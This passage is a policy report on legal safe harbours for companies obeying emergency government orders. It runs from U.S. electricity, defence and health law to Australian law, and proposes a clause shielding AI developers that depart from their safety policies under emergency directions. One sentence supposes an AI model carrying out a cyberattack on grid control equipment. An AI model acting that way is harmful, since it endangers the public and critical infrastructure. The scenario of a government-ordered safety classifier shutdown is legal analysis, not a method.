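In December 2015 the U.S. Congress added a safe harbour to section 202(c). An act that is "necessary to comply" with an emergency order but breaks a federal, state or local environmental law "shall not be considered a violation" of that law, and cannot lead to civil or criminal liability or a citizen's lawsuit under it. The protection also covers companies that obey an order voluntarily. The committee had explained in 2012 that this was meant for companies that an order named but could not legally bind.

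The word "necessary" is the clause's main limit. If Mirant could have run the Potomac River plant within the air-quality limit, exceeding that limit was not necessary and the clause would not have protected the company. At Potrero, there was no longer an order to obey. The clause therefore might not have helped in either of the cases that led Congress to write it, although it would help a plant owner that could not satisfy both the order and its permit.

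Officials must also limit any conflict between an emergency order and environmental law. They can only require a plant to run during the hours needed to meet the emergency, and as far as practicable, the order must be consistent with environmental law and minimise environmental harm. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires within 90 days. To renew it, the Secretary must consult the federal agency responsible for the environmental interest at stake and include the conditions that agency considers necessary. The Secretary can leave out a condition that would stop the order from working, but must publicly explain why.

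Congress also let companies keep their protection if a court later suspends an order or sets it aside. The protection covers whatever the company had to do while the order was in effect. The 2012 version of the bill did not include this rule. For environmental law, the rule solves the problem of Captain Little, who had to pay damages because the naval order he obeyed was invalid.

The clause does not compensate anyone. The Congressional Budget Office noted in 2012 that the bill would take away a right to seek damages under environmental laws. It expected the cost to be small because the department issued few emergency orders. Someone injured by the extra pollution might still sue under other law, such as negligence or nuisance, because the safe harbour covers only liability under environmental law.

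Since long before 2015, section 202(c) has let federal regulators set fair payment for a company's own costs if the parties cannot agree. Electricity customers usually end up paying.

### How the power spread

Lois Capps, a Democratic member of the committee, warned in 2012 that utilities might be "lining up around the block" for orders that excused them from pollution rules. McCarthy similarly said that a company with no fear of liability would have less reason to prepare early and avoid the conflict.

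*Unpacking Trump’s Use of Emergency Powers to Prop Up Coal*, from e-mc2.gr, counts only 12 uses of the emergency power under the first Trump administration and the Biden administration. All followed requests from utilities or grid operators, usually for permission to exceed emissions limits briefly.

The Energy Department greatly expanded its use of emergency orders under section 202(c), and plant owners had not asked for this. On 23 May 2025, a week before the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan was due to retire, the department ordered the plant's owner, Consumers Energy, and the regional grid operator to keep it available for 90 days. State regulators had approved the retirement. The department renewed the order every time it was about to expire and issued similar orders for plants in other states. It issued 21 section 202(c) orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in the following two years,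 according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. Seven generating plants have had to stay available past their planned retirement dates.

The first Campbell order addressed possible shortages in the summer of 2025, but later ones described emergency conditions that would continue in the near term and probably in later years, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (2026). By summer 2026 the national reliability organisation had lowered its rating of the region's risk to "normal", and its count of available supply excluded Campbell and the other plants under orders.

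In a brief filed in March 2026, the department argued that the Act defines emergencies broadly and gives it wide discretion, according to Mondaq's *DOE Orders On Availability Of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged In Court*. The argument had some basis in the Act's text, which ends its list of emergencies with "other causes". But according to Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE’s Use Of Emergency Authority To Prevent Coal Plant* (2026), the department's own regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply" of electricity, and the department said when it adopted them that its emergency authority was no substitute for prudent planning by utilities.

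On 11 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington set aside the first Campbell order. The court called section 202(c) "a narrow, last-resort backstop" for risks that need an immediate federal response. The department had relied on a reliability assessment, but that assessment found adequate resources for peak demand in the region, and the court held that the mere possibility of a shortfall was not an emergency. It also held that states and grid operators routinely deal with shortages expected several years ahead.

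By then the first order had been out of force for more than a year, and the department had replaced it five times. In November the department issued a seventh Campbell order, which CBS News' *Defying court order, Energy Department forces Michigan coal plant to stay open* describes as defying the court. The new order runs until 12 February 2027. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that keeping coal plants available had prevented blackouts and probably saved lives. Environmental groups replied that there is no evidence the Campbell plant was ever needed to prevent an outage. On 4 December the appeals court refused to reconsider its ruling, according to Goldberg's *DC Circ. Stands By Wipeout Of Energy Dept. Coal Plant Order* (2026).

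Consumers Energy put its net cost of obeying at $259 million up to 30 June 2026, after subtracting $239 million of revenue from the power market, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Orders Campbell Coal Plant Kept Available Into 2027*. That is roughly $650,000 a day, so the environmental groups' figure of more than $600,000 looks about right. Benesch notes that the ruling did not settle questions about recovering such costs.

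The safe harbour was only partly to blame for this. The President had declared an energy emergency and told officials to keep plants open, and they would probably have issued the orders without the protection. But the safe harbour removed one source of resistance, because owners could not object that running a plant would expose them to pollution penalties. The 90-day limit failed because the department could renew an order on much the same grounds, and each order expired long before a court could decide whether it was lawful. The FRONTIER Act bill would bar repeating a provisional order unless the facts had materially changed, which would be a stronger check.

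### Attacks on the grid

Section 215A of the Federal Power Act, which Congress added in the same 2015 law, covers grid security emergencies. A grid security emergency is an actual or imminent cyberattack, physical attack, electromagnetic pulse or solar storm that seriously threatens the reliability of critical electrical equipment. A cyberattack by an AI model on the equipment that controls the grid could qualify.

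The President must first identify the emergency in writing. The Secretary of Energy may then order whatever measures the Secretary judges necessary, with or without notice. An order lasts at most 15 days, and each extension of up to 15 days needs a new written determination from the President. This limit is much tighter than the one in section 202(c), because the Secretary can't extend an order alone.

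A company that obeys gets the environmental safe harbour of section 202(c) and another for breaches of the Federal Power Act. The second covers the reliability standards that an industry organisation writes and federal regulators approve. Neither safe harbour requires a court to dismiss a claim against a company that obeyed in a "grossly negligent manner". Suppose an order requires an operator to disconnect a substation. The operator is protected because the order makes the disconnection necessary, but it may lose that protection if its engineers pull the switch without looking at the screen that shows a repair crew at work inside. It would be less likely to lose protection for an ordinary mistake in carrying out the order.

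Congress was more generous about the company's costs. If obeying an order is expensive and the company cannot recover the money through its normal prices, federal regulators must create another way for it to recover what it prudently spent. When the order protects the supply to a critical defence facility, the facility's owner or operator pays the full extra cost. Neither rule provides compensation for people who are injured.

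The Energy Department's procedural rule for these orders, published in the Federal Register in 2018, encourages a company to ask for clarification at once if an order conflicts with existing regulatory requirements. Many conflicts arise because an official didn't know about a rule, and a phone call may resolve them.

### Priority orders in wartime industry

The Defense Production Act, which could force an AI developer to put a government contract ahead of its other work, offers much broader protection. Under section 707, nobody is liable for "damages or penalties" for an act or omission that results "directly or indirectly" from complying with a rule, regulation or order under the Act. As with section 202(c), the protection applies even if a court later declares the order invalid.

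Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas is the leading case on how the clause affects customers. Eastern ordered about a hundred jets in the 1960s, and the manufacturer delivered 90 of them late because military work had priority for parts and labour during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline about $24.5 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the verdict and ordered a new trial. Officials had often asked for priority informally rather than by formal order. The court held that delays caused by those requests could also be excused, because the Act authorised the policy and the officials could have compelled obedience.

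That ruling would help a developer that complies with an official's request by phone, but only if the official could have issued an order under the Defense Production Act. Courts have been stricter when the government only encouraged a company to act. In 2020, workers who caught Covid-19 at Tyson's meat plants, or their families, sued the company in state courts. Tyson argued that the cases belonged in federal court because it had been following federal directions to keep producing food. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2022, finding that officials had strongly encouraged Tyson to stay open but had never ordered it to.

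Hercules v. United States shows the limits of section 707 most clearly. In the 1960s the government required several chemical companies to make Agent Orange, a herbicide the military used in Vietnam, and dictated its formula. Veterans who blamed it for their illnesses sued the companies, which settled in 1984 for $180 million. Hercules paid nearly $19 million and then asked the government to reimburse it. The Supreme Court refused in 1996, by six votes to two. It held that section 707 provides immunity but not indemnity, so Congress had not promised to pay if a company lost money anyway.

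The government had argued for an even narrower reading, in which section 707 protects a company only from customers whose orders it delays to make room for the government's. The Court did not decide whether that reading was correct. If it was, a developer that rushed out a patch under a priority order would be protected against a customer whose project was delayed, but not against a third party injured by the patch. The words "directly or indirectly" seem too broad for that reading, but a company would take a considerable risk by relying on them.

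Hercules also shows how a company can lose the benefit of a good defence by settling. Veterans who stayed out of the settlement lost their cases because the courts accepted a separate defence for military contractors. Hercules had paid to avoid a trial that it might have won, and it could not recover the money from the government that had ordered the herbicide.

### Government directions in Australia

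Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 lets the government direct a company to act during a serious incident. It applies to eleven sectors, including energy, banking and data storage or processing, so it could cover a data centre that runs a frontier model. It would cover the model's developer only if the developer was responsible for a listed type of asset.

A minister must authorise the direction. The minister must first be satisfied, among other things, that the incident threatens something as serious as national security or economic stability, that the company is unwilling or unable to deal with it, and that no other regulatory power would be effective. The direction must also be proportionate and technically feasible. The authorisation lasts at most 20 days. A company that disobeys can be fined, and an individual who disobeys can go to prison for up to two years.

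In Australia, a company and its officers, employees and agents are not liable to any proceeding for damages over something they did or failed to do "in good faith in compliance" with the direction. Good faith is a lower standard than necessity. A company that honestly misjudged how much the direction required would have a good chance of keeping its protection under the Australian test, while an American power company would lose it. Anthropic would have preferred the Australian test in June 2026, when it cut off American customers whom the Commerce Department's letter did not cover.

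But this immunity leaves customers to bear their own losses. The Act creates no fund for people harmed by a direction, and a careless company may keep its immunity as long as it was honest. No court seems to have decided, in a reported case, how much carelessness is consistent with good faith.

The Act also requires many infrastructure companies to write a risk management programme and comply with it, much as California does with frontier developers. If a direction to act conflicts with the programme, the programme has no effect to the extent of the conflict. The company doesn't have to prove a defence or amend the programme first, and no regulator can treat obeying the direction as a breach. Of the clauses compared here, only this one expressly sets aside a plan the company wrote itself.

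### Immunity with a compensation fund

The Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness Act of 2005 (PREP Act) covers vaccines, drugs and devices that the US government wants people to use in a health emergency. Once the Secretary of Health and Human Services issues a declaration, companies that make or distribute the listed products, and the people who administer them, are immune from almost all claims for loss connected with their use, even if the government hasn't ordered them to act. The exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The FRONTIER Act bill would give its auditors immunity with a similar exception.

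In exchange, Congress created a federal fund for people who suffer serious injuries. It can pay medical bills that nobody else has covered, some lost income and a death benefit, but not compensation for pain and suffering or lawyers' fees. A person must file a claim within a year of receiving the product and cannot appeal the decision to a court.

Few claimants have succeeded. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that people had filed more than 13,000 claims by June 2024, nearly all about Covid-19 products. Officials had decided about a quarter of the claims and found roughly 3 per cent of those decided eligible for payment. Many people had missed the deadline or not supplied medical records. Some claims were surely weak, since people often fall ill after a vaccination for unrelated reasons, so the low success rate alone does not prove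 that the fund treats people unfairly. The slow decisions are harder to defend, because a right to claim from a fund is worth much less than a right to sue if most people are still waiting for an answer.

| Clause | Liability it removes | What loses protection | Who pays the injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Penalties and claims under environmental law | Acts not necessary to obey the order | No fund; claims under other law may remain |
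| Federal Power Act, section 215A | The same, plus breaches of the Federal Power Act and reliability standards | Unnecessary acts; gross negligence | No fund; claims under other law may remain |
| Defense Production Act, section 707 | Damages and penalties, though it is unsettled whether this includes injury claims by strangers | Acts that did not result from obeying | No fund; the company gets no reimbursement under this section |
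| Australian critical infrastructure law | Damages; the company's risk programme also gives way | Acts not done in good faith to comply | No fund |
| PREP Act | Almost all claims for loss from listed products | Wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury | A federal fund, for serious injuries only |

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Apart from the Australian rule on risk programmes, these clauses mostly settle conflicts between an order and a rule the company didn't write, or protect the company from claims for damages. Congress could excuse a power plant from an air-quality limit because a public authority had set it, but a frontier developer's two-week test comes from the developer's own safety policy.

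Congress could solve part of the problem by copying section 202(c) and replacing "environmental law" with "AI safety law", because the penalty for breaking the framework comes from public law, such as California's SB 53. A developer that had no choice but to skip the test would then not owe California a penalty, though customers could still bring contract or deceptive-advertising claims.

The word "necessary" would also be much harder to apply. Mirant could not rewrite the national air-quality limits when an order arrived, but a developer's board may be able to amend its own framework before the patch goes out. A state could then argue that breaking the framework was never necessary. If courts accepted this argument, companies would have to rush through amendments to qualify for protection, and each amendment would weaken the framework. If courts rejected it, a company could promise very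 strict tests to win customers, knowing that any urgent order would excuse it from them.

Officials would also struggle to limit the conflict between an emergency order to an AI developer and the other rules the developer must follow. Pollution limits are numerical, and the Energy Department can ask the EPA how much harm a few extra hours of smoke would do. But no agency can tell the Commerce Secretary what a shortened test would miss in a particular AI model. The developer knows the most about that, but it has a stake in the answer.

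The people affected also differ. Someone living near the Potomac River plant was protected by a public limit and had probably never read Mirant's statements about its emissions. A hospital may have chosen its AI supplier because the supplier promised to test every modified model for two weeks. If the government orders the supplier to skip the test, a clause modelled on section 202(c) would protect the supplier from liability to the government, but the hospital would still have paid for a test that was not completed.

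## Should developers be protected for obeying, and how should the rule be written?

A developer that obeys an emergency direction should not owe a penalty for breaking its published safety policy, provided it departed from the policy no further than the direction required. The case for also barring claims by people who were harmed is much weaker. If the direction itself made the harm unavoidable, the government that gave it has more reason to pay for it than the developer or the injured person does.

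### What have people proposed for AI?

No published AI proposal seems to deal specifically with developers that obey an emergency direction. The debate so far is about whether companies that follow the ordinary rules or accept outside checks should face fewer lawsuits. Anyone arguing about emergencies has to draw on that debate and on fields such as electricity and defence.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) comes closest, because it proposes both an emergency power and a rule on liability. Senior officials could recall a model or order specific mitigations, which would presumably include a patch. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. But complying with the federal regime would give a developer no immunity, safe harbour or presumption against liability under state law. Anthropic recommends almost the same wording for the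 liability rule. Neither ARI nor Anthropic discusses a company that skips a promised test because an official ordered it to.

ARI also wants developers to specify in their safety frameworks when they will halt a model, and to halt it whenever there is a dispute about whether a mitigation is adequate. That would prevent some conflicts, since a developer that doubted a patch would take the model offline. It would not help if the order required the model to stay in service.

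OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) opposes "blanket safe harbors" from responsibility for severe harms. In a commentary of the same title for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) says this position is not yet a standard, because OpenAI leaves open whether compliance should be a safe harbour or only evidence that a company took care. A safe harbour would end a case against a developer that had obeyed an order, whereas a judge or jury would still decide the case if compliance were only evidence of care.

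OpenAI had earlier backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would shield developers from liability for "critical harms" they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. The company may have changed its mind, or it may not consider conditional protection to be blanket protection.

Two other proposals offer developers protection in exchange for certification or disclosure. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes protecting developers from injury claims over customers' misuse of their models if they opt into certification by private bodies under government oversight. The RISE Act, a US Senate bill, would protect developers that publish details of their models, including known failures. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI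 developers to list training data* reports that a developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly or failed to update its documents within 30 days of finding a new flaw.

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns against extreme risks from AI, instead proposes a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable.

### Why protect a developer at all?

The simplest argument for protection is fairness. If the law requires a company to follow its safety policy but also lets an official order it to depart from that policy, the government should not fine the company for obeying. Supporters of the 2015 change to American electricity law made the same argument about pollution permits. It is most persuasive for penalties, where one public authority gives the order and another collects the money. It is less persuasive when a customer seeks compensation for lost files,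 because she had no more choice than the developer did.

Fear of liability could also slow a company down while its lawyers compare the risks. There is little evidence of this in AI. Anthropic switched off two models within about five hours in June without any promise of protection, and the proposed fines for refusing an order are much larger than those for breaking a policy. Liability probably affects how a company obeys more than whether it obeys. If an official would accept either a patched model or a shutdown, a company worried about breaking its testing promise has a reason to choose the shutdown, even when the patch is probably safe and many people depend on the service.

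Protection might also improve companies' policies. If obeying an official can mean breaking a precise promise and facing a $1 million penalty, a company's lawyers have a reason to recommend a vague promise. A safe harbour would remove that reason, although companies have others for being vague. Nobody seems to have measured the size of this effect.

### Would injured people lose their remedy?

A broad immunity could leave people harmed by a developer's compliance without compensation. If a developer released an untested patch to obey an emergency direction and a business lost its records as a result, the business would have no claim against the developer and might have none against the government either.

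A legislature can avoid this by protecting the developer only from the consequences of breaking its safety policy. Claims for negligence, breach of contract and misleading statements would still be allowed. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, call safe harbours that limit ordinary injury law "a risky bet" under uncertainty, which is greatest in an emergency. A legislature can't list in advance every check a careful engineer should run before releasing a patch, but a court can hear evidence afterwards about which checks were possible.

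A narrow rule should say that obeying is "not a violation" of the duty to follow the policy, not merely that nobody may collect a penalty for the violation. A company that had to depart from its policy should not have to defend that departure as an unlawful act in a different court. If the law only barred penalties, a violation would still exist, and private claimants could rely on it. A Californian customer might cite it under the state's unfair-competition law, and an injured person might use it under the AI LEAD Act bill to argue that the product was automatically defective. The "not a violation" wording prevents both arguments but still allows the injured person to show that the developer was careless.

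Congress would also have to mention state law expressly. California could excuse a breach of its own statute, but not a federal penalty or one imposed by New York.

A narrow rule leaves the developer exposed to liability for harm it could not have prevented. This is tolerable under ordinary negligence law, because a company that did everything possible in a day has a good defense. That defense would be much weaker under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, because the claimant would not need to prove carelessness. The bill would also bar liability waivers, which might remove the limits on damages in developers' contracts. A state that adopted strict liability would therefore have a stronger reason to make the government pay for harm caused by its orders.

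### Would developers take less care?

A developer that expects protection may prepare less for an emergency and work less carefully during one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raised a related worry about the AI Kill Switch Act. He told Reason that regulation can create "a sort of false baseline of safety", which companies meet and do not exceed (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026). A company could likewise treat an official's order as a complete list of what it has to do, though Thierer was not discussing safe harbours.

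Legal protection should cover a departure from a developer's own policy only if the developer could not reasonably have obeyed the order in time while staying closer to that policy. A developer given 24 hours to release a patch may have to postpone a two-week test, but it can still run a day's worth of that test, release the patch to a few users first and keep the old version ready in case the new one fails. If its policy promised those steps, it should still have to take them.

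The word "reasonably" is a deliberate compromise between strict necessity and good faith. Under a strict necessity test, a company would be penalized for a sensible decision that looked unnecessary a month later, while a test of good faith alone would protect an honest company that had hardly thought about the alternatives.

A harder question is whether the developer must take its model offline when the order allows that. If it must, the safe harbour will seldom apply under the FRONTIER Act, because a developer can usually obey a restriction by withdrawing the model. If it need not, a company could keep earning revenue from an untested model and call the departure necessary. The official is better placed to choose, because they can compare the danger of the patch with the harm of an outage across many users. The rule could therefore make withdrawal the default unless the official directs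 that the model stay in service. The official would then be responsible for that decision on the record.

The protection should not cover the original fault, such as the one that let attackers rob a bank in the earlier example. Some broader proposals might cover it. Under Ball's scheme, for example, a certified developer might escape the bank's claim if the attackers were the developer's customers, even if no official had intervened.

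Legal protection should also not cover carelessness in carrying out an order. For example, an order to release a patch by noon does not require an engineer to install it on the wrong servers.

### Would companies invite orders?

Suppose a developer wants to release an update before a rival does, but its policy requires two more weeks of testing. The update also fixes a security flaw, so the developer truthfully tells an official about the flaw and suggests an order to release the fix at once. The official gladly issues the order, and the developer releases the update early with legal protection. In 2012, a member of Congress raised the same concern about power companies and pollution rules.

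The rule could exclude directions that a company sought in order to avoid its policy. It must not exclude every direction that followed a company's warning, because that would give companies a reason to keep quiet about dangers. A court would have to determine the company's purpose, which is difficult to prove without records, so officials should have to record who first suggested the measure and keep the messages.

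Protection should also depend on a written direction, because a phone call is easy to misremember and may be only a request. A company that acted during the call would not be covered, but sending a two-line email afterwards would take the official little time.

Prompt disclosure makes an invited order harder to hide. The developer should tell the authorities that enforce its policy which promise it broke, why, and when it expects to keep it. It should then publish the same information, after a short delay if publication would help attackers. A legislature can enforce such a condition by removing the protection from a developer that misses the deadline, as the RISE Act does. Losing protection is a severe penalty for a company dealing with an attack, so the first notice should be short and the deadline should allow a few days.

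An end date limits what a developer can gain from an emergency order. Without one, the developer could treat a single urgent order as permanent permission to skip testing, which would in effect change its policy. The developer should finish the postponed test once the emergency has passed.

### If existing defences are good, why add another?

Existing law gives developers good defences against most business customers, and many companies could amend their policies before releasing a patch, so a new safe harbour would add little for them. It would mainly help with penalties for breaking a policy, where a company now has to rely on an uncertain pre-emption argument or a hurried board meeting. The public would lose little from a rule limited to those penalties, because the state would give up only a fine that it should not want to collect.

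Adding a rule carries a risk for developers. If Congress expressly protected them from penalties and said nothing about injury claims, a judge might infer that Congress meant to leave them with no defence against those claims. The rule should therefore say that it does not affect other defences.

The protection should also cover orders that a court later annuls. A developer usually has to obey before any court rules, and faster review would make it more common for an order to be annulled after a developer has obeyed it. Under ARI's plan, a court could reject an order within days of its taking effect. Anthropic lists a similar option, under which provisional measures would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld them.

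A developer should keep its protection for what it did before the ruling. Otherwise it would have to predict the judgment before obeying, and caution would often lead it to delay. The exception should be a developer that knew the official had no power to give the order. Doubt would not be enough to remove protection, since lawyers had serious doubts about the export-control letter in June and Anthropic still had to obey it.

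### Which objections would remain?

Some harm will be nobody's fault. If nobody could have found a defect in a patch within 24 hours, the customer, the developer or the taxpayer must still bear the loss, and whoever drafts the rule has to choose among them.

Legal protection for obeying emergency directions would also make developers' published promises less reliable. Strict conditions on that protection can make departures from the promises rarer, but customers would still lose a test they had relied on.

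A drafter also cannot make it easy to detect when a company has invited an order, because a company and an official who want the same result may never need to write down why. Any protection weakens developers' resistance to unlawful orders, but the narrow rule does so less than an immunity would, because the developer still has to consider who might sue it.

Finally, lawyers would argue about words like "reasonably". A rule without such words would be easier to apply, but it would have to protect either almost every company that received an order or almost none.

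### Four ways to protect a developer

A legislature could declare that obeying does not breach the developer's policy, bar all claims, or make the government pay. The developer could also write an exception into its own policy. The earlier example shows how these options differ. In it, 5,000 businesses each lose records worth $100,000 to an untested patch, and each can recover at most $20,000. Suppose they all prove their claims up to that limit and California can seek $1 million for the skipped test.

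| Approach | Penalty paid by the developer | Paid by the developer to customers | Paid by the government | Loss left with customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | $1 million | $100 million | None | $400 million |
| Narrow rule on policy breaches | None | $100 million | None | $400 million |
| Broad immunity, including from penalties | None | None | None | $500 million |
| Government indemnity for private claims | $1 million | None, after reimbursement | $100 million | $400 million |
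| Government fund that pays losses in full | $1 million | None | $500 million | None |
| Exception in the policy | None | $100 million | None | $400 million |

The narrow rule removes only the $1 million. This is small beside $100 million, but it is the only amount the developer owes because it broke its policy. The rest depends on the contracts and on whether the developer did its work properly.

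Broad immunity is the easiest rule to apply and gives the developer the most certainty. It also leaves customers with the whole loss, including any part the developer could have prevented.

The FRONTIER Act's immunity for licensed auditors is also broad, and its one exception, for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, is very narrow. The US House of Representatives text takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the PREP Act, which requires that the person acted intentionally for a wrongful purpose, knew there was no justification and disregarded an obvious danger. An auditor that followed its legal obligations and the Under Secretary's guidance could not be guilty of wilful misconduct. The injured person also could not demand the auditor's documents until the auditor had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

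Because the immunity covers only losses from a catastrophe, an auditor could be liable for a smaller loss but immune from a claim over a much larger one. The immunity comes without a fund for victims, although the PREP Act has one.

The sponsors presumably want to attract auditors to a market that hardly exists, and few firms would risk bankruptcy for an audit fee. For this reason, ARI accepts some protection early on, while the government is also examining the same risks. ARI would reduce the protection once officials began to depend on the auditors' work, and it warns strongly against making auditors immune from liability for their own negligence.

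Developers need no such encouragement to enter the market. They build the model, earn money from it and choose how to carry out an order. If Congress gave them the auditors' immunity, a developer that obeyed an order and all official guidance would be immune even if its own tests had predicted deaths. Still, the bill would oddly give almost complete protection to auditors, who choose their work, and none to developers, who cannot refuse an order.

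Government indemnity puts the cost on the government, which gave the order. This might make officials more careful, although the effect would be weak if the money came from a general government account rather than the agency's own budget. It might also make them hesitate when they ought to act. The developer would have less reason to limit the damage, so the indemnity should exclude careless work and leave the company to pay a share of the cost. If that share were 10 per cent, the developer in the example would pay $10 million and the government $90 million.

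An official could not promise a government indemnity during an emergency without authority from Congress, because American agencies generally need that authority to make open-ended commitments to pay. The Future of Life Institute's model bill would void contracts that force others to indemnify a frontier developer. That ban seems aimed at contracts with developers' customers and suppliers, but a legislature that wanted both the ban and a government indemnity should expressly exempt the indemnity.

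An indemnity repays only what the developer owes, so it does not help a customer whose contract limits the claim. A compensation fund can pay that customer directly, but it is the most expensive approach, and officials would have to decide thousands of claims. A fund limited to death and serious physical injury would cost less and would help the people least able to bear the loss. The PREP Act's fund has been slow, which suggests that officials should have a deadline for deciding claims and that claimants should have a right of appeal.

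An exception in the policy needs no new legislation, and customers can read it before they buy. But each company writes its own, so one might excuse itself only after a binding order, while another might do so after any request from any official. The Under Secretary could prescribe a standard exception without an amendment to the FRONTIER Act, which requires the Under Secretary to set minimum requirements for frameworks, including how developers respond to safety incidents. A standard exception would still not excuse a developer from a statutory duty, such as reporting an incident by a deadline.

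Combining a narrow rule with a small fund for physical injuries would address both the fairness argument and the most serious objection to protection, and would cost much less than full indemnity.

### An illustrative clause

The following clause was written for this report and does not come from any bill. It adopts the narrow rule and leaves compensation to separate legislation. A legislature could reasonably choose other time limits.

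> **Obeying an emergency direction**
>
> 1. If a written emergency direction makes it necessary for a developer to depart from its published safety policy, the departure does not violate a duty under federal or state law to follow that policy.
> 2. A departure is necessary only if the developer could not reasonably have obeyed the direction on time with a smaller departure. A departure can be necessary even if the developer had the power to amend its policy. It is not necessary if the developer had the power to withdraw the model, unless the direction requires the model to stay in service.
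> 3. This clause does not excuse the fault that led to the direction or carelessness in carrying it out. It does not apply if the developer sought the direction to avoid its policy, or obtained it with information the developer knew was misleading.
> 4. If the direction requires the developer to weaken a safeguard, this clause applies only after the developer has given the authority its relevant test results and the authority has confirmed the direction in writing.
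> 5. The developer must report the departure within 72 hours to the authorities that enforce its policy, and publish it within seven days. The authority that gave the direction may delay publication by up to 30 days if publication would increase the danger.
> 6. The developer must return to its policy as soon as it reasonably can. Protection ends at that time or 30 days after the direction ends, whichever comes first.
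> 7. If a court sets the direction aside, the developer keeps its protection for what it did before the ruling, unless it knew the official had no power to give the direction.
> 8. This clause does not limit claims for loss or injury under other law, or any defence to them.

### The 24-hour patch

Suppose an official orders the developer in writing to release a patch within 24 hours and keep the model in service. The developer starts its two-week test, runs the most important parts first and releases the patch on time. It reports the early release on the second day, makes it public on the fifth and finishes the test on the fourteenth. The clause protects the developer throughout, so no state can penalise it for releasing the patch early.

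If the direction had not required the model to stay in service, the developer could have withdrawn it until the test was complete, so it would have no protection for releasing the patch early. Most orders under the FRONTIER Act would leave developers that option. The clause would help more under the AI Kill Switch Act or ARI's proposal, which both seem to allow orders to repair a model.

The test might also fail on the ninth day, when the policy would probably require the developer to withdraw the model but the direction would still forbid withdrawal. The developer should send the result to the official at once and ask for a change. While the direction stands, the clause still protects the developer from a penalty, but customers can sue if the new fault harms them. A court would consider how quickly the developer had warned the official.

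### The carelessly installed patch

Now suppose the engineer skips a ten-minute check and the patch erases a law firm's files. The developer still owes no penalty for postponing the two-week test, because the direction made that necessary. But the direction did not make it necessary to skip the check, so if the policy promised the check, the state can seek a penalty for that omission alone.

The law firm can sue because the clause does not affect its claim, although its contract may limit what it recovers. If an immunity like the auditors' were extended to losses of this size, the firm would recover nothing, even if it proved wilful misconduct, because the exception for such misconduct covers only death and serious physical injury. If a shield like the one in Illinois's SB 3444 covered such a loss, it would also defeat the claim unless the engineer had been reckless.

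### The hospital

A hospital uses a model to decide which scans a doctor should read first. An official orders the developer to shut the model down, the scans go back into an ordinary queue, and a patient with a brain bleed waits too long.

The clause has very little effect here, because a shutdown seldom breaks a safety policy and the developer therefore usually faces no penalty. The patient's claim against the developer is weak under existing law, and she may have to sue the hospital for having no adequate backup. If the hospital had reasonable procedures and the shutdown was justified, she may recover nothing from anyone. Her situation is the strongest argument for a government fund, because the state chose to protect the public in a way that injured her.

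Better orders could prevent some of these injuries. The US House text of the AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary, when writing the general rules on shutdown capability, to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the possibility of moving users to a backup system. The bill does not expressly repeat that duty for individual orders, which need only be proportionate, but Congress could add it. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Secretary limit an order to particular users or purposes, so an official could give hospitals a few hours to switch to a backup.

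Hospitals can prepare as well. TechTarget advises technology managers to consider a possible AI shutdown in their supplier contracts before any law requires it. A hospital could ask for access to an older model, or at least immediate notice. If an order exempted hospitals and the developer cut them off anyway, the developer could not rely on the clause for any resulting breach of its policy, and the patient would have a better claim for negligence.

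### The order to remove a safeguard

An official orders a developer to switch off a classifier so that a federal agency can work without interruption. The developer's tests suggest that outsiders could then get working attack code, and its policy forbids releasing the model without the classifier.

The developer must first look for a smaller departure from its policy. If it can switch off the classifier for the agency's accounts alone, the clause does not protect it for switching it off for everyone. It must also send its test results to the official. If the official reads them and confirms the direction in writing, the developer may obey without a penalty for breaking its policy. This exchange takes perhaps an hour, and it prevents an official from claiming later that nobody mentioned the danger.

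If attack code escapes and criminals use it to shut down a water company, the water company can still sue the developer. That is unfair to a developer that objected and then obeyed a binding order. But full protection would remove much of the developer's financial reason to challenge the order in court, and the water company had no opportunity to object. Congress could reduce the unfairness by having the government pay such claims when the developer had disclosed its results and sought whatever review was available. This would give the developer a reason to resist before obeying, and the water company could still sue.
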